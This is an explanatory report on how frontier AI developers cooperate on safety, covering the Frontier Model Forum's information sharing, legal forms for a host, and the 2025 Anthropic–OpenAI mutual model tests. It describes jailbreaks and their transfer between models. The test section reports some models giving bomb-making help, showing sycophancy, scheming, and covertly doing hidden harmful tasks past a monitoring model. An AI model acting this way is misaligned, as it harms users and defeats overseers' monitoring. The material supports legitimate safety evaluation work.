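# Institutions that can host AI developers' cooperation on frontier safety

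## What AI developers cooperate on and what a host must provide

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they cooperate on some safety work, such as warning one another about attacks, testing one another's models and negotiating common rules. In 2023 several of them promised the White House to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses their conduct against this wording. The promise did not specify what kind of organisation the forum or mechanism would be. Two companies can cooperate under a contract, but a larger group needs someone to admit members, keep the files, hold the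 money and settle disputes. The host is the organisation that provides the legal form, rules and staff for this work.

### Why competitors cooperate at all

One reason for AI developers to cooperate is that the same attack can work on different companies' models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any harmful request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes how attackers can develop a universal jailbreak on an open model, which anyone can download and probe, and then use the same text against a larger proprietary model. A company that hears of a flaw in a competitor's model can check its own for the same flaw before an attacker finds it. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives this reason for setting up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, a body through which companies in the same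 sector exchange security warnings.

Flaws do not carry over to every model, though. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The best-defended companies, which have the most to teach, therefore probably have the least to learn from cooperating. Their most plausible motive for cooperating is to avoid the harm a competitor's accident would do to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to argue that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry.

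Cutting costs is a more ordinary motive for cooperation. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing time, and companies that each build their own test repeat much of the work. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists reduced duplication as one benefit of exchanging evaluation methods and adds that joint testing can catch blind spots peculiar to one company.

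Cooperation is hardest when a precaution costs a developer more than that developer gains from it. Suppose each of *n* developers can take a precaution that costs it *c* and lowers the common risk by an amount worth *b* to every developer. A developer that acts alone gains *b* − *c*. If all act, each gains *nb* − *c*. Whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, everyone is better off if all take the precaution, but each does better by skipping it, whatever the others do. With six developers and *c* = 3*b*, each gains 3*b* if all cooperate, but a lone defector gains 5*b*. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same structure in preparing for AI accidents, where everyone shares the benefits but the costs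 fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity.

Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was that the level of risk depends on all frontier developers and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic had an interest in justifying the change, but people with less to excuse hold a similar view. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government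 to help build the tools for slowing development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026).

The model above also assumes that everyone knows *b*. They do not, and their uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Investment collapsed when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay or what crossing it would do, even among players who preferred the cooperative outcome. He infers that letting each company see how the others would respond may improve cooperation considerably, even without any legal commitment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is less hopeful about voluntary arrangements because an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them. This disagreement matters for the choice of host, since an organisation needs far less power to reveal companies' intentions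 than to enforce their promises.

### Four kinds of task

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant facts, usually in confidence. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023, have exchanged collections of working jailbreaks, according to the Forum's own *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which gives no numbers. Information sharing differs from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Sharing goes in several directions and mostly happens before anything has gone wrong.

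Technical collaboration produces something usable, such as a test set, a tool, a specification or a research result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's models and published the findings, without using a host. Felstead considers it a shortcoming that the exercise covered only models already released to the public. Customers would already have been exposed to any danger it found.

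Standard setting turns good practice into written, checkable requirements for several companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body to do this, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One of its jobs would be to set practical benchmarks for safety promises the three have already made. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta belongs to the FMF and takes part in its exchange of warnings. The tasks are worth keeping separate because a company can accept one kind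 of cooperation and refuse another.

In a mutual commitment, developers agree to limit or delay something on the understanding that others will do the same. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, a group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists among the industry's joint commitments on capability thresholds and release decisions. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, so they have not agreed on a common limit. A coordinated pause would go much further. A writer in Lawfare thinks it may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

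Conditions can also lower safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has reserved the option to reduce its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the level of safeguards for all.

### Why warnings and tools need different hosts

A file of working jailbreaks can be used to attack models, and each additional recipient is another place it can leak from and another competitor who might learn something commercially useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Hosts therefore usually admit few members, verify their identity and security, limit sharing to a narrow list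 of topics, and set rules on what recipients may do with the material. The Forum sees two ways that open-ended mandates fail. Members may flood each other with items nobody can use, or a warning may never reach the team that needs it because no one was responsible for receiving it.

Trust of this kind also needs protection against free-riders. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive any. Commercially sensitive details about how a company trains and deploys its models would go only to government. They concede that safety information and commercially sensitive information overlap. For example, an advanced alignment method, which makes a model behave as its developers intend, reduces risk and also improves the product. A host cannot settle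 such cases with a definition, so somebody has to judge each one.

A shared tool, such as a safety test, needs a host that is open in almost every respect. If one company writes a safety test and is the only one to run it, outsiders have little reason to believe the result. A shared test becomes more useful each time another contributor finds a mistake in it or another developer reports a score on it. Contributors are often strangers, so the host cannot rely on personal trust. It needs licences that state who may copy, change and sell the work, a public record of changes, and a way to settle technical disputes in the open. If members must first pass a security check, there will be too few of them to do this work well.

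Practitioners seem to want both information sharing and shared security tools. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of work in AI security. Trusted systems for sharing information and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. An open repository of security tools and guidance ranked first in cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten in importance. The group is small, and its ranking shows what people in the field want but not whether either would work.

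Public and confidential work overlap. Developers who see a test's questions in advance can train their models on the answers, so even a public benchmark may need a secret portion. The FMF has used its confidential exchange to build evaluation datasets on cyber and biological risks, and it intends to circulate some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Whether material should be public depends on how much harm it could do if misused. A host that wants to do both kinds of work needs two sets of rules and probably two groups of members.

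### The organisational models

Most existing and proposed hosts fit one of these descriptions:

- A coordination forum is a small body that the cooperating companies govern and fund themselves. The FMF is one.
- A consortium is a membership organisation with a wider purpose and many kinds of member, such as companies, universities and charities. It does its work through groups.
- A working group is a chartered group inside a larger organisation, with its own scope, chairs and outputs. It normally borrows the parent's staff, contracts and rules.
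- An open source foundation is a non-profit that holds the assets of software projects, for instance their trademarks and bank accounts, and runs the projects under public licences and rules.
- An alliance of alliances is an umbrella body whose members are themselves alliances, consortia or networks. A developer typically takes part only through one of those members.
- A self-regulatory organisation sets rules for the firms in its own industry and checks or disciplines them, with or without government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is the model for SAFA, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

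Earlier writing on institutions for advanced AI focused mostly on governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four international models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to the technology, and a joint safety research project. The models drew on precedents such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the nuclear research centre CERN, and they included companies mainly as participants.

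### Legal forms

A US non-profit usually incorporates under state law and claims exemption from federal income tax under a paragraph of section 501(c) of the tax code. The paragraph it chooses affects whom it may serve and who will fund it.

A trade association falls under 501(c)(6), the paragraph for business leagues. It must promote the common interests of a line of business, and it may not pay out profits or exist to perform services for individual members. Companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share spent on lobbying. The association may lobby freely on matters that concern its industry.

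A charity falls under section 501(c)(3), whose listed purposes include education, science and testing for public safety. It must serve the public and may benefit particular companies only incidentally. Most such charities can receive tax-deductible gifts, and grant-making foundations find them much easier to fund. Charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates for office.

A closed exchange of warnings among a few competitors looks more like the work of a trade association, a 501(c)(6) under US tax law, and a free public test suite looks more like the work of a charity, a 501(c)(3). In practice, organizations that do similar work can have different tax statuses. The Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation both support a great deal of open source software, but the first is a 501(c)(6) and the second is a 501(c)(3). Neither status exempts the members from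 antitrust law.

The third option is to house the project inside an existing tax-exempt organisation instead of creating a new one. The parent signs the contracts, employs any staff, holds the trademarks and receives the money, sometimes through a subsidiary kept for the purpose. The project may have its own name, steering committee and budget, but legally outsiders deal with the parent or that subsidiary. This arrangement saves months of setup and gives the project tested licences and policies from the start. However, it makes the project dependent on the parent, whose board usually has final authority, and a project that wants to leave has to negotiate to keep its name.

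### Seven questions to ask of any host

Labels such as "alliance" or "forum" reveal little about how an organisation works. The answers to seven questions reveal more:

1. What is its legal form? This settles who can sue and be sued, and whose interests the directors must serve.
2. Who may join? A host can admit any organisation that pays, or only companies that train models above some level of capability.
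3. Who decides? Votes may go by member, by size of fee or by technical contribution, and a seat on a committee may carry no vote at all.
4. Who pays? A body that lives on the fees of five companies will find it hard to offend one of them.
5. How does it handle secrets and intellectual property? Confidential exchange needs limits on use and onward disclosure, while joint development needs licences for copyright and patents.
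6. What comes out? Some hosts produce software or test results that outsiders can inspect, and others produce private warnings, whose worth only the members can judge.
7. What happens to a member that breaks the rules? The host may do nothing, publish the breach, suspend the member or expel it. Expulsion hurts only if membership is worth having. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds a limit that no sanction removes: a self-regulatory body can bind its own members, but it cannot reach a company that never joined, or somebody who modifies a downloaded model at home.

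## Agreements between developers and the Frontier Model Forum

When two developers cooperate without a host, under a contract or sometimes an informal understanding, each keeps its own staff, files and lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic worked this way when they tested each other's models in 2025.

### The mutual tests of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A companion report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

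Each company tested the other's models through their public API, which any paying programmer can use to send requests to a model. The tests therefore did not include the instructions and filters that ChatGPT and the Claude app add. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models, because these would have blocked many test requests. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface o3-pro required. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

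Anthropic tested what the models would do in tempting or high-stakes situations. A version of Claude played the user, inventing scenarios from about 250 starting instructions, and another copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually without information about which model was being graded. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model from either company, and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When the operator's instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making improvised bombs, usually after no more than a plain request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

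Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's on one test, in which a model had to do an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at this sabotage far more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made OpenAI's reasoning models perform below their actual ability.

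OpenAI tested four areas. The Claude models were strongest at respecting the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority between an operator's instructions and a user's. Both matched o3's perfect score on guarding a password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although errors by the automatic grader explained the gap in one scenario. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests of scheming, where a model covertly works against the people it serves, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

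The exercise was better at finding faults than at showing whose models were safer, and neither company thought these results could support a ranking. OpenAI's testers had developed many of their attack dialogues on particular models and then replayed them word for word to others, which might have had quite different weaknesses. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts.

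OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though some of the scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, went beyond its usual tests. It thought common testing software would make future rounds easier, and that government evaluators such as CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could help with this. Anthropic's researchers expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of their testing. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would scale better, because coordinated exercises take a lot of organising and often require experience with models the testers do not know well. Both companies thought the next improvement would come from shared tools, which a private agreement between two companies is poorly suited to maintain.

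### Talks about a second agreement

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 relayed the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Under it, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to retain the other's data.

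Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a negotiation that was still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investment site, reported that the deal had failed after reaching the contract stage. The word "neared" in The Information's headline is consistent with both accounts. None of these reports describes a signed agreement.

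A binding contract would have been firmer than the 2025 pilot, but it would still have left out unreleased models, which Felstead saw as a shortcoming of the pilot. If the promise not to retain data covered test transcripts, outsiders also could not have rechecked the findings later.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Anthropic had suggested a limited government waiver from antitrust law, which Lehane considered unnecessary. The three companies are also planning a standards body, SAFA.

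### What two companies can and cannot arrange

Mutual testing is one of seven forms of direct collaboration that Felstead lists. Developers could also tell each other about accidents and near-misses, exchange methods for testing and aligning models, pool computing power for safety work, jointly build models for safety tests, write common technical standards, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. He thinks direct relationships allow deeper work than a forum does, because companies can make binding commitments and their engineers can work side by side. He sees a forum as suited to general principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information.

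This seems right for testing, where engineers on both sides have to solve practical problems together, but less convincing for a pause. Felstead describes a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it and does not publish the related research. The other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes only after someone has analysed the danger and the safety thresholds have been met.

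Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with one another and hire a third party to run the tests. They could each make a separate agreement with the same auditor, who would tell all of them when any model failed. Or a law could require the pause. The shared auditor comes close to being a host, since one outside organisation would hold every company's results and trigger every company's obligations.

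OpenAI makes a related promise in its Charter, a statement of the company's principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Felstead objects that the Charter does not define which projects would count or how anyone would judge that they were close. As written, the promise is an intention to negotiate, and OpenAI would decide when it applied.

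These agreements do little for outsiders. A contract normally gives rights only to the companies that sign it, so customers, smaller developers and governments cannot use it to require a test or make a developer fix a flaw that the test reveals. The public learned the results of the 2025 tests because both companies chose to publish them. The two companies also picked the tests and graded the answers, and each had a reason to be tactful because the other was about to publish findings about it. Nothing suggests that either held back, but outsiders cannot check.

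Pairwise agreements also multiply quickly. For every pair of *n* developers to have one, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Six developers need 15, and a seventh adds six more, whereas with a common host each developer signs only once. Until every pair has an agreement, two developers can share a warning that doesn't reach a third whose model has the same flaw.

### How the Frontier Model Forum is organised

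The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6) trade association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the FMF named these six companies as its members in May 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules have loosened in one respect. At the founding, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members had to develop and deploy models that were more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this would have excluded a company whose models only matched the leader's. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company somewhat behind the leaders can therefore qualify if its model beats those that were already in wide use a year earlier.

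Besides capability, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in 2024, required applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Applicants also had to show that they supported outside research and testing, and commit to funding the Forum and taking part in its activities for at least three years. Finally, they needed an internal safety process that "may lead to" the delay or suspension of a release. This last criterion is weaker than it looks, because a company can meet it by keeping the option to delay, without saying when it would do so. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause did not obviously violate it.

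Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. In the 2024 version of *Our mission*, the Forum promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but the September 2026 version no longer mentions one. Neither version explains how the operating board votes, or whether the four founding companies have more say than the two that joined later.

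Members' fees fund the Forum. Its mission page doesn't list the fee amounts or the number of staff. US tax-exempt organisations generally have to make their annual returns available to the public, and these show total revenue and the number of employees but not what each member paid.

The Forum states that it does no lobbying, although its tax status would allow it. It still publishes public comments alongside its issue briefs and technical reports, and it advises governments in general terms on how to design incident reporting. Members that want to influence a particular bill have to do so themselves or through another association.

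The Frontier Model Forum has five workstreams. Three cover biological risks, cyberattacks and nuclear risks. The fourth covers the security of AI systems, and the fifth covers frontier frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

The Forum pays for research outside its member companies through the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at more than $10 million in October 2023. That was the initial sum announced, not the total of grants paid. The Forum reported on grants for research into biological risks in June 2025 and announced new grantees that December. The $10 million is a small sum for the companies behind the fund, but it helps fund the work of people who could never join the Forum.

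### The information-sharing agreement

The founders tasked the Forum with setting up secure channels for exchanging safety information, and it took more than a year and a half to produce an agreement. The Forum started by circulating material that members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI issued reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about them. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers worked out what else the companies might share and what legal protection they would need. All members had signed the agreement by 28 March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

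The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share details of a likely attacker, a method of attack, or technical traces that help others recognise it.
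- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still listed the same three types of information in mid-2026. Members may share this information with each other but don't have to. Non-members cannot contribute or receive information under the agreement. The Forum's announcements do not specify whether a sender can choose which members to inform or must inform all five others, and they mention no deadline.

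Recipients may use shared material only for certain purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum published nine of these in May 2026. Most concern defence, such as detecting threats, strengthening safeguards, finding a company's own security gaps and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the material in safety research, in evaluations, and to train models if the training addresses a known safety gap. For example, if one company shared a collection of jailbreaks, a recipient could try them on its own model, generate similar examples and train the model to refuse them. Using the collection to persuade customers that the sender's model was unsafe seems to fall outside all nine purposes.

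These limits make sharing less risky for the sender, but they depend on the recipient's honesty, because a company cannot easily forget what it has learned about a competitor's model. The Forum describes legal and technical arrangements that keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not explain how these arrangements work or who checks that recipients stick to the permitted uses.

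In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. It also said that members' contributions had helped it write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. None of its examples was a capability of concern, though the Forum said members had shared the information the agreement covers, so such exchanges may have happened. Capabilities of concern are the hardest information for a company to share, because reporting that an unreleased model can do something dangerous tells competitors how far its developer has got, while a jailbreak is a fault that attackers may find anyway. Sharing them would be the best test of the agreement, but there is less public evidence of it than of the other kinds of sharing.

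The Forum also planned a pilot in which non-member companies would share information voluntarily, starting with other frontier developers. It wanted further channels to governments and other interested parties where needed. In May it still described the expansion as work in progress.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Besides separating information sharing from incident reporting, the Forum's May 2026 brief sets both apart from incident response.

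| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities see what is going wrong | To contain the damage and recover |
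| Who | Industry, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

Suppose a developer's testers find a jailbreak that gets its model to write working attack code. Warning other developers is information sharing, which the FMF's agreement covers. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the law may require the developer to notify an authority, and telling the other five companies would not satisfy that duty. Blocking the criminal's account, fixing the safeguard and helping the hospital are incident response. The agreement may help members prepare for legal reporting and incident response, but the FMF does not act as an emergency service.

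The Frontier Model Forum warns lawmakers that companies would share less information if taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report. It therefore wants voluntary channels to handle near-misses and other early signs, and reporting duties to apply only above clear thresholds. It also argues that if deadlines are too early, companies will write reports before anyone understands the cause, and that reports are of little use to an authority that lacks the staff to act on them.

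The last point is hard to dispute. The Forum has a stake in the reporting thresholds, since its members would have to do the reporting and it wants them to help write the definitions. Narrow definitions spare regulators many trivial reports, but they also leave more events in a private channel that regulators cannot see. A company that would rather not report something could describe it as a near-miss and share it with five competitors instead. A sensible rule would protect sharing without letting it replace a report that the law requires.

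### Sharing about distillation

In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copied their models through distillation. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but the companies object when others use it on their models in violation of their terms of service.

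City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* credits the story to Bloomberg, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* gives a fuller account. Most of the story comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the exchange through the Forum. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so only the unnamed sources describe their involvement.

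The exchange plausibly gives developers a better chance of recognising attempts to copy a model and identifying who is behind them. Someone copying a model through distillation has to send it many requests, and can spread them over many accounts and several providers so that no single developer sees the whole pattern. The same sources told reporters that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance permitted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, partly to deal with distillation.

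Whether this counts as safety work is debatable. Developers argue that copied models often lack safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a pathogen. But distillation also costs developers money: billions of dollars of profit a year, according to one person familiar with estimates by US officials. The companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on it. Their cooperation shows that members can use the channel to share information when they all gain commercially. It is much weaker evidence that a member would share something that helped its competitors if that meant losing an advantage.

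### A public scale for jailbreaks

The Forum has since also worked more publicly. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a first version of a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Comments are open until 21 December 2026. Companies that rate the same jailbreak differently struggle to compare findings and may fix a minor flaw before a serious one.

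The scale scores a jailbreak on four components, each from zero to three. Severity depends on capability gain, which is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, and capability scope, which is how many kinds of attack it makes possible. The likelihood that somebody will use it depends on how easy it is to deploy and to discover. Severity and likelihood combine into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts for most and limits how far the other components can raise or lower the rating, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Getting a model to help flood a website with traffic may score zero on capability gain, because attackers can already buy that service.

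The baseline rises as other models and tools improve, which suits a security team deciding what to fix first. But if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less capability from jailbreaking other developers' models. Ratings may then fall even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous, so a fall over several years would not show that models had become safer. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors reach similar ratings. According to Tom's Hardware, it advises against relying on the scale for now.

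With this framework, the Forum is moving from private warnings towards the common standards that SAFA's founders also want to write. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied supportive quotations for the launch, but Meta did not. That is consistent with Mark Zuckerberg's objection to industry-wide safety standards, but a missing quotation is weak evidence and does not show that Meta has left the Forum. In September 2026, the Forum's mission page still described a board of member representatives and funding from members' fees.

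### Objections and the Forum's replies

Felstead remarked in November 2025 that very few details of the Forum's information sharing were public. The Forum has since published its February update and May brief, and it promises more. The list of permitted uses added real information. The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks and the names of suspected attackers secret. But it could publish how many items members shared in a year, how many of the six contributed and how long recipients took to fix a flaw. These figures would be of little help to an attacker. The Forum describes the first year's results as promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but without such figures, outsiders have to take this on trust from an organisation that those companies fund and supervise.

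The Forum also has little visible power over its members. Its published criteria concern admission and mention no penalty for a company that later falls short. Its announcements describe no consequence for a member that receives warnings from others and sends none. The brief's warning about fear of penalties is a good argument against punishing candour, but it does not apply to a member that contributes nothing or uses a competitor's information to win customers. The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed would deal with members that contribute nothing.

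The narrow membership is harder to judge. The Forum argues that a small group with a precise list of topics brings together the teams who can act on a warning, and that its members are the companies most directly engaged in solving these problems. But by planning to admit other frontier developers to the exchange, it concedes that six members are too few. Membership gives a company access to warnings but does not ensure that it acts on them. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both did poorly on the AI Security Leaderboard, and while xAI is not a member, Google has been one from the beginning.

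Chinese developers are the most difficult case. Most of their models are open, and jailbreaks can carry over from open models to closed ones, so these companies would be useful partners in an exchange about vulnerabilities. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling its models. If the Forum let them into its present exchange, it would give the methods for detecting distillation to the companies its members suspect of distilling their models. It could invite them to share only vulnerabilities, but it would need separate rules for them, and its members would have to trust companies they have publicly accused.

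## Working groups inside larger consortia

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum had to incorporate it, hire staff and negotiate rules before their companies could exchange anything in confidence. A working group inside an existing organisation avoids most of this. It can also include participants the Forum leaves out, such as academics, smaller companies and charities. But because so many people are involved, it is usually poorly suited to sharing confidential information.

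### How a working group starts and finishes

A working group usually begins with a short proposal in which a few members describe a problem, the output they want and who will do the work. If the parent consortium's board or technical committee decides that the topic fits the organisation's purpose, it approves a charter that sets the group's scope, its outputs and sometimes an end date. The scope matters legally because, in many standards bodies, members' promises to license their patents cover only work within it. A company's lawyers will therefore want to read the charter before its engineers join.

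The parent then appoints chairs, or the group elects them. Chairs set the agenda, run the meetings and decide when to end a discussion. Larger groups split into workstreams with their own leads. MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, has a group on risk and reliability with two chairs, four workstreams and a half-hour call every Monday. Volunteers need no particular experience or education to join, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Other groups admit only employees of paying members, or only organisations that have signed a research agreement.

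Most groups decide by consensus, which requires less than unanimity. The chairs look for general agreement with no sustained opposition on an important point, and they try to resolve objections before moving on. If that fails, many groups can vote, usually with one vote per organisation so that a large company gains no extra votes by sending more people. Consensus protects minorities, but it also lets a stubborn member delay a draft or weaken it until nobody objects.

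Contributors normally keep the copyright in their text and code and give the parent consortium a broad licence. Patent terms vary more, with some bodies requiring free licences and others accepting a reasonable fee. If the parent pays for material, it can demand ownership, as MLCommons did with the questions for its safety test.

The working group sends its finished draft to the parent consortium, which may hold a legal review, a public comment period or a ballot of all members before publishing it. After publication, someone has to correct mistakes and issue new versions. This upkeep is unusually demanding for AI, because attackers keep finding new methods and developers replace their models every few months.

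### What the parent lends and what it costs

MLCommons is the clearest example of a consortium giving a working group legal protection. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) records the consortium's latest filing with the US antitrust authorities. A company that wins a US antitrust case can normally recover three times its losses, but the Act limits awards against registered ventures to actual losses in specified circumstances. Registration does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. MLCommons first registered in 2020, before it formed its safety group, so the group did not have to set up a registered venture of its own.

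The parent consortium also supplies staff and a pool of members. In the MLCommons safety group, volunteers made the design decisions and paid contractors handled most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Neutrality is harder to provide, because although developers have less reason to distrust a grade from a consortium than one from a competitor, the consortium's leaders may work for a company it grades. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, is president of MLCommons and co-chairs the group that grades Google's models. His co-chair, Joaquin Vanschoren, is an academic, and the group works by consensus, so Google cannot simply dictate the results, but it is still closer to the process than most of the companies being tested.

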